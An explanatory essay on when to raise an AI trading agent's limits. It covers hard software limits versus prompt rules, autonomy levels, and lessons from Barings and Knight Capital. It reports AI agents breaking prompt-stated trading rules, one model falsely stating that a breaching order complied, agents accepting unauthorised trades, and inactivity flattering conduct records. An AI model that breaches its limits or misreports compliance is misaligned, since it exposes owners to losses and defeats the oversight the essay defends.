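# Raising an AI trading agent's limits on the strength of its track record

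## Limits, records and autonomy: the basic ideas

An AI trading agent is software, usually built on a language model, that decides what to buy and sell and can send the orders to a market. Suppose one runs in a brokerage account and may hold at most $50,000 of shares. It has traded for three months without breaking a rule, and its developer now asks the account's owner to raise the limit to $250,000. A 10% fall in the shares would cost the owner up to $5,000 under the current limit and up to $25,000 under the new one. The owner has to decide whether three months without a violation justify the higher limit.

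Trading firms have long faced this decision with people. A junior trader starts with a narrow mandate (the written statement of what one trader may trade, and within which limits), and the firm widens it as the trader builds a record of sound conduct. Doing the same with software is harder than it looks, because the owner has to establish which limit is going up and exactly what was recorded during those three months.

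### From a decision to a trade

*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, describes the usual agent as running in a loop. The agent takes in prices, news and company filings, retrieves earlier trades from its memory, works out a candidate trade, and passes it to an execution module, which turns it into an order. The result feeds into the next round.

An agent's reasoning step produces only a proposal. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) places approvals, position limits, logs and emergency stops between that proposal and the action that reaches the market. Two agents with nearly identical proposals can therefore differ sharply in how fast, and on what scale, those proposals become trades.

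An order placed online goes to a broker, who chooses where to send it. *Trade Execution* (2013), a guide from the US securities regulator, the SEC, points out that many people who trade online wrongly assume they have a direct connection to the market. An agent's orders in an ordinary brokerage account likewise go from the owner's or developer's software to the broker, and only then to an exchange.

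Any of these points can stop an order. FIA, the futures industry's trade association, recommends a maximum order size at all three in its *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), which covers AI as well as older systems. The trader's own check keeps an order within the trader's risk tolerance. The broker's check enforces what the broker decided when it reviewed the customer, and the exchange's check keeps out orders large enough to distort the price for everyone.

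In the United States, SEC Rule 15c3-5, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), requires brokers with market access to reject orders that would exceed pre-set credit or capital thresholds, orders outside appropriate price or size ranges, apparent duplicates, and orders in securities the customer may not trade. The broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control", except that it may pass some regulatory checks to a customer who is also a registered broker. The thresholds protect the broker and the market, so an owner with $400,000 in the account who wants the agent to stop at $50,000 needs someone to set up a further check.

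### The kinds of limit

A ceiling on holdings is one limit among several, and the owner can raise one while leaving the rest alone.

- Order size: the most that a single order may buy or sell. Traders call this a "fat-finger" limit, after the mistyped extra zero. FIA's advice is that systems should refuse every order in an instrument for which nobody has set one.
- Position: the most the agent may hold at once, which is the $50,000 in the example. The check has to count orders still waiting in the market. Otherwise an agent holding $45,000 could leave four $5,000 orders waiting and finish the day with $65,000.
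- Loss: a stop-loss closes a position that has fallen by a set fraction of its cost. A drawdown halt looks at the whole account. Drawdown is (W<sub>max</sub> − W) / W<sub>max</sub>, where W is the account's value now and W<sub>max</sub> its highest value so far. An account that peaked at $50,000 and stands at $44,000 has a drawdown of 12%, so a halt set at 10% would already have stopped the agent from opening new positions.
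- Order rate: how many messages the agent may send per second, or how many times a strategy may trade and re-enter the market before a person has to switch it back on. Cancellations should always get through, since blocking them adds risk.
- Instruments and venues: a list of what the agent may trade, and where.

*Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes an agent that trades in prediction markets, where people bet on events. The agent works under most of these limits at once. It also has a cap on the total it can stake on any one event. This cap is easy to overlook, but it matters because ten small bets on the same election amount to one large bet.

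### Hard limits and instructions

The owner can write the $50,000 ceiling into the prompt, the text the model reads before it decides. Alternatively, someone can program the ceiling into software outside the agent. Only the second method creates a hard limit, which the agent can neither change nor exceed.

Both kinds of limit were used in DX Terminal Pro, a 21-day event in which 3,505 agents traded their users' real cryptocurrency. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a "Trade Size" slider that users could move, which only shaped the prompt, and a separate maximum trade size that the software enforced whatever the model proposed. The agent could swap tokens but could not withdraw funds or change its own settings. Tests before the launch gave some idea of how erratic a prompt's influence can be.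 When a sentence about the 2.3% cost of each trade was in the prompt's eighth paragraph, 3% of the agents' written reasoning mentioned it. When the sentence was moved to the first paragraph, with the same model, wording and market, 74% did.

*ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI models break trading rules given in their prompts. Each model traded a simulated $100,000, and separate software checked every order. On average, the software rejected 8.9% of the orders from GPT-6 Astra, 11.5% from Claude Fable and 18.9% from Kimi K3. The rates changed little when the researchers supplied a few account details that the prompt had left out, to 7.8% for Astra and 12.3% for Claude Fable, so missing information does not seem to explain most of the rejections. In one case, an older model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, wrote that a share had risen 15.4%, well past the 10% daily band the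 rules allowed, but still stated that its order complied with every constraint and sent it.

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, cite a test from the paper *Authority-Inference Separation* in which researchers tried 36 times to get an unauthorised trade through. An agent that acted directly accepted all 36, and an agent with rules in its prompt accepted 20. In a third design, the agent could only propose trades, and separate software checked each one against the mandate. That design accepted none of the 36 and still passed all 8 legitimate trades. This was a small, purpose-built test, but its results agree with those of the larger experiment. If the owner's $50,000 ceiling exists only in the prompt, separate software should enforce it before anyone considers raising it.

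An agent cannot exceed a hard limit, but the people around it can change the limit. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that oversees US brokers, covers both hard blocks and soft blocks; a soft block holds an order until a member of staff reviews and releases it. FINRA has also found firms without adequate procedures for approving a threshold increase during the day, recording the reason, and restoring the old value afterwards. If nobody reverses a temporary increase, the agent keeps the higher limit without anyone having decided that it should.

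### More money or less supervision

The owner can promote the agent by raising its limit to $250,000, by letting it trade without a person approving its orders, or by doing both. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines autonomy as separate from permission to act, so even an agent that can only make proposals may face a limit on their value.

The ceiling and the approval requirement interact. While a person approves every order, a reckless $200,000 purchase goes through only if both the agent and the person make a mistake. Without approvals, only the ceiling limits the damage. It therefore seems better to raise the ceiling first and keep the approvals, as long as the approver pays enough attention to the requests. An owner who gets forty a day will probably start approving them without checking.

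Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) set out the best-known scale for the second dimension in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and name each level after the role left to the user. Their running example is a research assistant, which the examples below adapt to trading.

| Level | Human's role | What a share-trading agent does |
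|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The owner chooses the strategy and the shares. The agent looks up figures and drafts an order on request, and nothing goes to the broker until the owner approves. |
| 2 | Collaborator | The owner and the agent divide the work, say technology shares for the agent and the rest for the owner. The owner can rewrite or take over the agent's part at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and trades. It asks for the owner's view on some questions, such as whether to hold a share through an earnings report. |
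| 4 | Approver | The agent trades alone and stops only when it gets stuck or meets a condition the owner has set, such as any order above $5,000. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent trades alone. The owner can read the log and press an off-switch. |

Trading fits this ladder a little awkwardly. A level 1 agent needs approval before every action, while a level 4 agent seeks it only for consequential ones. But every order moves money and so could count as consequential, which makes it unclear where to put an agent that devises the whole strategy but needs approval for each trade. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) handles this case better with four steps designed for finance: the agent retrieves market data, proposes trades, submits approved orders, or executes and adapts by itself.

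Feng and colleagues treat the level as a design choice, separate from how capable the agent is, so a better model is not in itself a reason to move up. They also separate autonomy from what they call agency, which depends on the tools the agent can use. A hard limit restricts what an agent can do rather than how often it consults anyone, so a level 5 agent can sensibly have a $500 ceiling, and a level 1 agent can work on orders worth millions. The levels don't include a rule for when to move an agent up. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) criticizes such taxonomies in general for this omission, and several groups have since written promotion rules.

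### Conduct and profit

The three clean months could refer to the agent's conduct record or its profit record. The conduct record is the history of whether the agent kept to its limits, its instructions and the law, regardless of what it earned. The profit record is the history of its gains and losses.

An agent can easily have a good conduct record and a bad profit record, because most rules cover what an agent may do, not what would be wise. An agent that puts its whole $50,000 into one permitted share and loses half of it may have broken no rule. Ren and colleagues report that in PortBench, a test of models as portfolio managers, models that followed every rule still suffered large drawdowns under stress, and 90% of the combinations of model and risk profile did worse in 2024 than putting equal amounts into everything. The reverse also happens. Suppose the owner's instructions allow only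 large companies, and the agent buys a small drug developer that doubles in price. The breach improves the profit record, so an owner who looks only at profits will reward it.

An agent that profits in one market may also fail to profit in another. In LiveTradeBench, another test in the same survey, GPT-4.1 earned the best return on shares but lost more than 30% on prediction markets.

If software makes it impossible for the agent to hold more than $250,000, the owner doesn't need to trust it to stay below that figure. The agent's conduct record still matters for everything software can't check order by order, such as whether the agent trades on information it should not use or follows the intent of an instruction as well as its wording. The profit record helps the owner judge whether giving the agent more money is worthwhile. It makes sense to treat good conduct as a condition for any increase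 and profit as the reason for wanting one.

An agent's conduct is hard to measure. Under a hard limit, every completed trade is within bounds, so the evidence of conduct is in the orders the software blocked. DX Terminal Pro had a 99.9% settlement rate, but that figure covers only transactions that had already passed the checks, and Barton and colleagues count the rejected ones separately. An inactive agent can also look obedient. In the ReguSim experiment, Astra sent no orders in 42.5% of its sessions, against 10.7% for Claude Fable, and each of those sessions counted as zero rejections. Without those sessions, Astra's average rejection rate rises to roughly 15%, above Claude Fable's 13%, which reverses their order.

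It also matters who keeps the record. Ren and colleagues rank statements from a broker or an exchange above anything the agent reports about itself. They give an invented example in which the agent's books show 3,000 shares and the broker's show 2,800.

### What to ask of any scheme

Anyone who ties an agent's limits to its record has to decide what counts as evidence: profits, completed trades, blocked orders, or behaviour in tests designed to provoke a breach.

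FIA recommends that staff independent of trading manage changes to position limits whenever possible. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026) accepts compliant operation as support for an upgrade, but holds that "no agent earns authority automatically" and asks for documented human approval for each upgrade.

Whoever sets an agent's limits also has to choose how often to reconsider them. Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers to review their controls at least once a year. The DX Terminal Pro agents ran 12 to 15 times an hour, day and night. At that pace, an agent would make more than 100,000 decisions between annual reviews.

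A drawdown halt cuts an agent's limits automatically, but it responds only to losses, so an agent that makes money while ignoring its instructions will never set it off.

An agent's track record may no longer apply once the system changes. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that state the highest level at which an agent may operate. A certificate would lapse when the agent's model, prompts, tools or surroundings change, with a quicker renewal for minor updates. Han wants fresh authorisation after any material change, meaning one large enough that the owner can no longer learn much from earlier testing. Such changes can be hard to spot because vendors update the models they host, so the version running may not be the one a firm tested. Changes to the rest of the set-up matter too. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) found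 that settings and order mechanics shaped behaviour more than the users' written strategies did. If the developer in the opening example replaced the model at the end of the second month, the owner has one month of evidence about the present agent and two about its predecessor.

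## How human traders earn wider limits, and what went wrong at Barings

When a bank raises a trader's limit, it is at least trusting the same person who built the track record. It also has a procedure to follow, because regulators and risk managers have spent decades writing rules for how firms should set, check and change what each trader may do. Those rules cover in detail who approves a limit and how often someone must review it, but they give much less guidance on how much good trading justifies a higher one.

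### From the simulator to a wider mandate

Optiver trains its interns with an exam and practice in simulated markets, and it has a harder simulation for traders with six months' experience, according to the firm's *Where AI trading models work (and where they still fall short)*. Optiver is a market maker, a firm that quotes prices at which it will buy and sell and tries to earn the gap between them.

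Mistakes in a simulator lose no money, so the first real evidence comes from a small mandate with the firm's money. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Definition of trading desk*, part of the international capital rules for banks, requires each trader to be on a desk with one business strategy and a head trader who directly oversees the group. The desk must have a list of permitted instruments, clear limits and well-defined trader mandates. For example, a new trader on a government bond desk might start with a mandate to trade bonds with maturities of up to five years, in one currency, with a position of at most $5 million.

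KPMG's *Trader mandates* (2021) recommends a mandate for each person as well as for the desk, so that a junior trader's can be narrower than a senior colleague's. KPMG, which sells advice on mandates, was responding to a review by the UK's bank regulator, which found significant weaknesses in how banks designed and ran them. The paper also recommends that banks use software to check every trade against the mandate, and keep all mandates in one place with a log of every change.

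Reviews then happen at different intervals. The Basel rules call for a daily report on limits, including any breaches and what the bank did about them. Banks that trade actively within the day also need reports on intraday limits. Profit and risk reports are due at least weekly, and senior management must review the limits themselves at least once a year. The US Federal Reserve's manual for bank examiners (*Overview of Risk Management in Trading Activities*, 1998) sets the same annual minimum. It also calls for the bank to revisit the assumptions behind a limit when its strategy, its appetite for risk or the market changes, so the annual review is best understood as a backstop. KPMG adds periodic recertification, in which the bank confirms that each mandate is still right. Without it, a trader who moves to another desk could keep the old permissions for years.

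Suppose the bond trader asks after a year to raise the limit from $5 million to $20 million. The head trader may well support the request, but KPMG thinks control staff outside the trading business should approve it. The Federal Reserve's manual similarly says that the people who monitor limits should be fully independent of trading, and that examiners should check whether their pay creates incentives that conflict with the job. A head trader who receives a share of the desk's profits gains when a junior colleague bets more and wins, but doesn't pay back the same share when the bet loses. The same bonus would bias a risk manager toward allowing larger bets.

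A trader may also need a higher limit for a single afternoon. Limits "need not be absolute" under the manual, which allows a temporary increase if senior management outside the trading area agrees beforehand, at least orally, and the bank then records the approval in writing. That policy is reasonable for people who can call for approval and expect trouble if they don't, but not for an agent that might send the order anyway. The hard limits described earlier therefore matter more for software than they did for the bond trader.

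Neither the Basel chapter nor KPMG's paper specifies how many months, trades or clean reviews a junior trader needs to qualify for wider limits. Banks leave that to the judgment of whoever reads the record.

### What reviewers look at besides profit

*Trading Risk*, an extract from the book *Red-Blooded Risk*, is a practitioner's account of that judgment. It describes setting each trader's limits in tiers: positions the trader may hold without approval, larger ones that need the risk manager's approval, and still larger ones that need the desk head's. The limits can differ between positions closed the same day and positions held overnight.

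The author expects traders to use their limits, and asks why if their positions stay far below them. The stated reason is that a seat on a trading desk is expensive and has to earn a return. An unused limit also makes it harder to judge whether a trader should be promoted. If the bond trader has never held more than $1 million, a year without a breach is little evidence of how that person would behave with $5 million at stake, and even less with $20 million. Similarly, three clean months with $8,000 invested are weak support for giving the agent in the opening example a limit of $250,000.

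Reviewers also want to know why a loss happened. An experienced risk manager, on this account, learns to spot traders who hold a losing position out of pride, take a profit early out of fear, or become reckless after a big gain or loss. The Basel rules help by requiring each desk to write down its strategy in advance, including how it expects to hedge and how long it expects to hold positions. If the plan was to hold a bond for two days and the trader still has it three weeks later at a loss, the reviewer can ask about that specific departure from the plan.

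Unexpected gains deserve the same questions. In its manual, the Federal Reserve tells examiners to investigate substantial changes in trading earnings as well as in the size of positions. That advice is hard to follow because people are reluctant to question a colleague whose profits fund their bonuses.

Concealment is punished more severely than an ordinary breach, for which an explanation may be enough. *Red-Blooded Risk* gives the example of "putting trades in a drawer", which means making a trade that binds the firm and not entering it in the system. The slightest hint of this is grounds for immediate dismissal, however small the trade. The severity makes sense because a reviewer relies on the record for every other judgment, and one missing trade puts all of it in doubt.

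### Cutting capital after a loss

Some hedge funds replace part of this judgment with loss thresholds. A multi-manager fund divides its money among teams, or "pods", that trade independently. The best-known thresholds are Millennium's, which the Wall Street Journal reported and eFinancialCareers relays. If a manager who runs $1 billion loses $50 million, or 5%, the fund takes away half of the capital. At a loss of $75 million, or 7.5%, the manager will probably lose the job. The Wealth Advisor, citing the same report, adds that the fund occasionally makes exceptions and that 15% to 20% of its people leave each year.

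Halving the book punishes the manager but also gives them more room to be wrong. After losing the first $50 million, the manager is $25 million away from dismissal. A further fall of roughly 2.5% would lose that much on the full book, compared with about 5% on half the book. The cut also slows recovery, since earning back $50 million on about $500 million takes a gain of around 10%. The trader Brent Donnelly, whom eFinancialCareers cites in another article, points out that a trader who loses $10 million at a bank starts the next year with a clean slate, while one at a hedge fund has to make the money back before earning a bonus.

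In practice, firms apply the formula loosely. Millennium gave one manager $2 billion and cut it to $1.5 billion as he fell out of favour. Under the published thresholds, he should have been able to lose $100 million before any cut, but eFinancialCareers reads Bloomberg's reporting as implying that he was never allowed to lose that much.

A known threshold also changes how people trade before they reach it. *The Kelly growth optimal strategy with a stop-loss rule* (2013) studies this mathematically. It describes hired traders with a small part of a larger fund, who typically lose their job when they are down about 25% for the year. The Kelly rule, its starting point, says what share of your capital to put at risk if you want it to grow as fast as possible in the long run. With a permanent stop, the best policy is to apply that share only to the money above the stop:

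position = k × (W − S)

Here W is the current value of the book, S is the value at which the fund closes it, and k is the Kelly share. With a $100 million book and a stop at $75 million, the trader starts by sizing positions as if the capital were only the $25 million cushion. After a $10 million loss the cushion is $15 million, so positions should shrink by 40% even though the book has fallen by only 10%. A trader who follows this rule cuts risk well before the fund does. Software could set an AI agent's hard limit with the same formula and recalculate it after every trade.

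According to the paper, no strategy can guarantee that the book won't hit the stop unless it takes no risk at all, because prices can jump past the level at which the trader meant to get out. This applies to both human and software traders.

Automatic cuts can also harm others in the market. In *Are we underestimating changes in financial markets?* (2025), Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, warned that multi-manager funds can exaggerate price moves by forcing their pods to sell quickly in a crisis, and that different funds often hold similar trades. The following month, during a fall in technology shares, another such fund, Balyasny, had to stop out several of its managers, Hedgeweek reported. Thousands of AI agents with the same drawdown halt could plausibly exaggerate price moves in the same way, but faster.

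All of these rules depend on someone knowing what the trader has really lost.

### Barings

Barings was Britain's oldest merchant bank when it collapsed on 26 February 1995. The official inquiry, the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995), traced the losses to a single trader in Singapore, Nick Leeson. Leeson declined to cooperate, and the Chancellor, Kenneth Clarke, told Parliament that the inquiry could not establish Leeson's motives or whether he acted alone (Hansard, 1995).

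Officially, Leeson was allowed only to carry out clients' orders and to do what Barings called switching. Futures on the Nikkei 225, Japan's main share index, traded in both Singapore and Osaka, sometimes at slightly different prices. Leeson was to buy in the cheaper market, sell the same amount in the more expensive one, and reverse both trades when the gap closed. Because the two positions offset each other, a fall in Japanese shares should cost almost nothing. *Not Just One Man*, a case study that reproduces the inquiry's tables, notes that he had no permission to hold unmatched positions of his own or sell options.

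Leeson did both, almost from the start, and put the results in an account numbered 88888. The National Library Board Singapore's *Collapse of Barings* dates the account to 3 July 1992, the month the Singapore unit began trading on the local exchange, SIMEX. Officially, it was for trades that inexperienced staff had made by mistake. Leeson asked a systems consultant to leave the account out of the daily reports to London, and by the end of September it contained losses of S$8.8 million.

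Besides hiding losses, Leeson had to show a profit from switching. He produced one with cross-trades, in which the same firm is both buyer and seller. On 20 January 1995, in a genuine trade on the exchange, account 88888 bought 6,984 Nikkei contracts from the official switching account at an average price of 18,950. Leeson then had the settlements staff enter the trade in Barings' own books at an average of 19,019, split into several smaller trades to look like a normal day's work. Each point was worth ¥500 per contract, so the change moved about ¥240 million from the hidden account to the official one. Five such entries within a week created ¥2,245 million of false profit.

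He could give those instructions because he ran the back office, whose staff confirm and settle trades and check them against other firms' records. At most banks, these are the people who would catch a false price.

| Period | Profit Leeson reported | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | +£8.8 million | −£21 million |
| 1994 | +£28.5 million | −£185 million |
| 1995, to the collapse | +£18.6 million | −£619 million |

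By the tests on the previous pages, Leeson's reported record was excellent. It showed profits rising every year, a flat book and no breaches, but it was clean because Leeson supplied it himself. His reported drawdown was zero, so a drawdown rule like Millennium's would never have been triggered. His bosses proposed a bonus of $720,000 for a year in which he had lost $296 million.

His false profit record also protected him from scrutiny. Net profits at the Singapore unit rose from S$2 million in 1992 to S$20 million in 1993, and Euromoney's *Why Barings was doomed* quotes a colleague who called him "the blue-eyed boy who could do no wrong". In August 1994, the bank's internal auditors warned that he held too much power because he ran both trading and settlement. They recommended taking four duties away from him, including supervising the back office and signing off the reconciliations with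 SIMEX. A manager in Singapore told them that this would happen immediately, but it never did. According to the National Library Board, the bank kept him in place because of his experience and the profits he had generated.

Barings' managers might have asked how a trade with so little risk could earn so much. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) reports that at one point they attributed more than 60% of the revenue of the bank's worldwide derivatives business to Leeson's arbitrage. If the gap between two exchanges was worth that much, larger rivals would have been competing it away. The deputy chairman did ask whether others could copy the business, but he was worried about how Barings could protect its position.

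The case is useful because there was good evidence that didn't depend on Leeson's word. The Osaka exchange published his position there every week, and it grew from about 3,000 contracts before the Kobe earthquake of 17 January to 19,094 a month later. Barings had set no gross limit, which would have capped each side of a matched trade separately, because it assumed that the two sides cancelled out. If it had capped the Osaka side, London could have found a breach in public data. SIMEX also wrote to the Singapore office on 11 January about a shortfall of about $116 million in account 88888, and the manager who received the letter let Leeson draft the reply.

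The clearest evidence was the cash Singapore requested. An exchange demands a deposit, called margin, from anyone who holds futures, and asks for more as losses grow. London and Tokyo had sent Singapore $354 million by the end of 1994 and sent another $835 million over the next two months, bringing the total to about twice the group's capital. Nobody checked the requests against Leeson's reported positions, though London could have applied the exchange's margin formula to those positions and seen that he was asking for far too much. The requests also looked odd because, day after day, they came to a round sum that split exactly in half between clients' trades and the bank's own. The group treasurer noticed this and attributed it to sloppy bookkeeping.

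In January, the earthquake sent Japanese shares down, and Leeson bought more futures as they fell. He had also sold 70,892 options that would make him money only if the index stayed roughly where it was. Barings, whose capital was around £350 million, had lost £827 million by the time administrators took over, or £927 million including the cost of closing the positions.

The losses at Barings grew too quickly for periodic reviews to be a reliable safeguard. At the end of 1994, after two and a half years of concealment, the hidden loss was a little over £200 million, and the bank might have survived its discovery. According to The Independent, inspectors in Singapore thought Barings could probably have averted collapse until February 1995, because it had incurred only a quarter of the eventual losses by the end of January. The Reserve Bank of Australia notes that another quarter or so came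 on a single day. An annual review in December would have caught the problem if it had covered the right account, but a quarterly review in March would have come too late.

An AI agent that can write to its own books has the kind of control Leeson had over his back office. Barings shows why an owner should trust the broker's statements over the agent's and regularly check that the cash in the account matches the positions the agent reports.

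### Limits checked once a day

A bank with honest books can still miss a breach if it checks its traders' positions at the wrong time. In 2023, Societe Generale parted with two traders in Hong Kong after an internal review found risky options bets that its risk systems had not detected. Bloomberg Law's *SocGen Traders in Asia Exit After Options Bets Go Undetected* (2024) reported that the bank lost nothing on the trades but could have lost hundreds of millions of dollars.

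The bets were on Indian share indices and ran from morning to afternoon. The positions were closed before the bank drew up its books, so the books showed no breach of any limit, according to Republic World's *Former SocGen trader rebukes management over unauthorised trades*. The bank called it a one-off incident. One of the traders, Kavish Kataria, denied hiding anything. He wrote that superiors in Hong Kong and Paris received his profits and losses every day, NBC DFW reported, and that the bank had made him a scapegoat for a lapse in its own risk system. If he is right, his superiors had the information they needed and didn't act on it.

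Societe Generale may not be unusual. *SG trader dismissals shine spotlight on intraday limit controls* cites risk experts who say that many banks rely on daily reports and cannot monitor intraday limits in real time. An agent that makes a decision every five minutes could build up and close a dangerous position dozens of times between two daily reports. A reviewer should ask for the largest position the agent held at any moment, not just its position at the close.

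### Where an agent differs from a junior trader

Much of what keeps a trader honest is outside the mandate. Leeson pleaded guilty to two charges and was sentenced to six and a half years in prison, of which he served about three and a half. A court then ordered that half of his later earnings go to Barings' liquidator. These penalties didn't stop him, but they help explain why most traders with the same opportunity behave honestly. Even a lesser offence can end a career, so a junior trader who hopes for thirty more years in the business has a lot to lose by hiding a single trade.

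An AI agent has no career, and its owner can't fine or imprison it. There is little reason to think that the prospect of being switched off restrains it as the prospect of dismissal restrains a person. The developer and the owner can still be penalized, which gives them a motive to build good controls but doesn't restrain the agent when it chooses an order. This seems to me the weakest point in the comparison with human traders, and a reason to ask for more evidence from an agent than from a trainee with the same record.

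Replacing failed agents can also make a track record misleading. *The Kelly growth optimal strategy with a stop-loss rule* mentions hedge fund managers who closed a fund after a steep drawdown and opened another. That is slow and embarrassing for a person, but a developer can replace an agent with almost no effort. Suppose a developer runs 20 careless agents, each with a one-in-four chance of getting through three months without a breach. The chance that at least one has a clean record is 1 − 0.75<sup>20</sup>, or about 99.7%. If the developer deletes the others and shows the owner the survivor, its three clean months are almost no evidence that it is careful, so the owner needs to know how many agents the developer started with.

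Copying an agent also increases the possible loss. When a bank promotes a trader to a $20 million limit, it gets one trader with that limit, but an owner who approves $250,000 for one agent can run ten copies by the evening, with $2.5 million between them. Copies that read the same news are likely to make the same mistake at the same time, whereas ten junior traders would make different ones. The owner therefore needs to cap the copies' combined position as well as each copy's own.

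Some of the differences favour the agent. A firm can run it through a thousand simulated crashes before it trades real money, and can replay one difficult morning with small changes to see how it responds, which is more testing than a trainee would tolerate. An agent also doesn't occupy an expensive seat, so the firm is under less commercial pressure to give it a bigger book. Keeping it on a small limit for another six months costs the owner little beyond some possible profit.

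Optiver has tested language models much as trainee traders are tested. Quintin Brown, a trader who had moved to the firm's applied AI team, gave the models the exam that Optiver sets its interns and a mock version of the six-month assessment. The median intern scored 61% on the exam, and the models were broadly comparable with the interns in many areas. They handled most of the mathematics, could calculate a fair price, and made most of their errors on harder questions, such as how to quote prices around an election. In the mock assessment, newer models did better than older ones but still fell short of Optiver's traders.

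The models' typical failure was to adjust a price correctly for one piece of news and trade on it, but then not adjust for the next. Some models identified that the trader opposite them was probably better informed, described how to respond, and still traded at a price that would lose money on average. Models also often traded too little when they found a trade with a positive expected value (the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities), or hedged the position away.

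That last weakness could make a conduct record look better than it should, much as inactivity did for Astra's record in the ReguSim experiment. If a newer model then trades with more conviction, the owner may see for the first time how the set-up behaves near its limit.

Passing both tests would show that a model can price and trade competently in a simulation. Optiver does not report testing whether a model would keep to a limit when a profitable order exceeded it, or disclose a loss it could hide. Exams for human traders have the same gap. Leeson passed Singapore's official futures trading test in June 1992 and opened account 88888 within weeks.

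## Releasing trading algorithms in stages: Knight Capital and the rules in force

Trading software, unlike a human trader, can change overnight without the firm that runs it noticing. This happened to Knight Capital, a large US broker, on 1 August 2012. The resulting fault lasted about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million.

### Knight Capital

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The fullest account of its failure is the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). The fault was in SMARS, a router that split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent those to exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange planned to open a new program for retail investors' orders on 1 August, and Knight wrote new code for SMARS so its customers could take part.

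The new code was supposed to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left on its servers. To switch on the new code, Knight reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched on Power Peg. This was safe only if Power Peg was gone from every server.

Power Peg had also changed since anyone last used it. It once counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped sending child orders when the parent was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of SMARS and didn't retest Power Peg. Without the counter, Power Peg would keep sending child orders after the parent order was complete.

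Technicians began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. One technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg. SMARS turned 212 customer orders into millions of child orders, which produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading, so other investors bought and sold at distorted prices.

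Knight's staff tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made things worse because those servers then began running Power Peg as well.

From about 8:01 that morning, a Knight system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before trading began at 9:30.

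Most of Knight's checks applied to orders before they entered SMARS. Knight didn't compare the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it, a check that would have shown millions going out for 212 coming in. The unwanted trades collected in an account with a $2 million position limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could block an order. The position grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a hard limit would have taken effect almost at once. Senior staff saw the account filling up on a monitoring screen, but the screen didn't display the limits or raise alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

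A manager reviewing SMARS in July 2012 would have seen a router that handled 1% or more of all US share trading. However well it had run, its record covered only the period before Knight reused the flag. Power Peg's history was no better as evidence, because Knight had only used it with the counter in place. Moving a counter and reusing a flag are both ordinary maintenance, and either could have looked too small to justify new tests.

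Knight installed the code in stages, but when live orders began, they went to all eight servers at once. The exchange's program hadn't opened yet during the installation, so the days between 27 July and 1 August can't have shown how the new function handled real orders. Sending one small order through each server, under a low hard limit, would probably have exposed the fault for very little money.

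### The limits RTS 6 requires

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which the industry calls RTS 6, sets detailed rules for releasing trading algorithms. The UK kept the regulation when it left the EU. It applies to investment firms, so it doesn't directly bind a private person who runs an agent in a brokerage account, but it is the closest thing in force to a rulebook for raising an AI trading agent's limits.

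Article 8 requires a firm to set limits before it deploys an algorithm. The limits cover the number of instruments traded; the price, value and number of orders; the positions the strategy may build; and the number of venues that receive orders. A recital, an introductory passage that explains the purpose of the binding articles, adds that these limits should be cautious and that the firm should watch the algorithm more closely than usual.

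The same recital applies this to algorithms that have already succeeded on another venue. Suppose an algorithm has traded shares successfully in Frankfurt for three years with a €10 million position limit, and the firm now wants to run it in Paris. The firm should start it there under cautious limits, as it would a new algorithm. Its record is evidence of how it performs with Frankfurt's order book, prices and trading firms, and some of that won't carry over to Paris.

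A person designated by senior management must authorize each deployment or substantial update, and the firm must test the result in an environment separate from live trading. For every material change to the software, the firm must record when it happened, what it was, who made it and who approved it. Article 11 requires a deeper review for larger changes. Knight would have failed to meet these basic requirements because it had no written deployment procedure for SMARS.

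Article 9 requires a self-assessment and validation every year. The risk management function writes a report on the firm's algorithms, strategies and controls, the internal auditors check it, and senior management approves it. The firm must fix any deficiencies it finds. The assessment includes stress tests at twice the highest volume of messages and trades of the previous six months. Raising a cap on order numbers fivefold could therefore take the system well past what the last test covered.

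RTS 6 has no test for when a firm may raise an algorithm's limits. The word "cautious" suggests that the first limits are temporary, but the regulation sets no minimum period or number of trades and doesn't define a clean record. A firm could comply with Article 8 by setting a low limit on Monday, and the text doesn't specify what the firm must learn before setting a higher one on Friday. Presumably the drafters thought the right test depended too much on the strategy and the market for a general rule.

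European law already ties some trading limits to track records, but they are the records of firms, which regulators can punish. Under Article 15 of the regulation, a firm must base its market and credit risk limits on its own experience, including how long it has been engaged in algorithmic trading. A broker that gives a client direct electronic access to a market must review the client's past trading behavior and, where available, its disciplinary history. The broker's limits for that client must reflect this assessment and later reviews.

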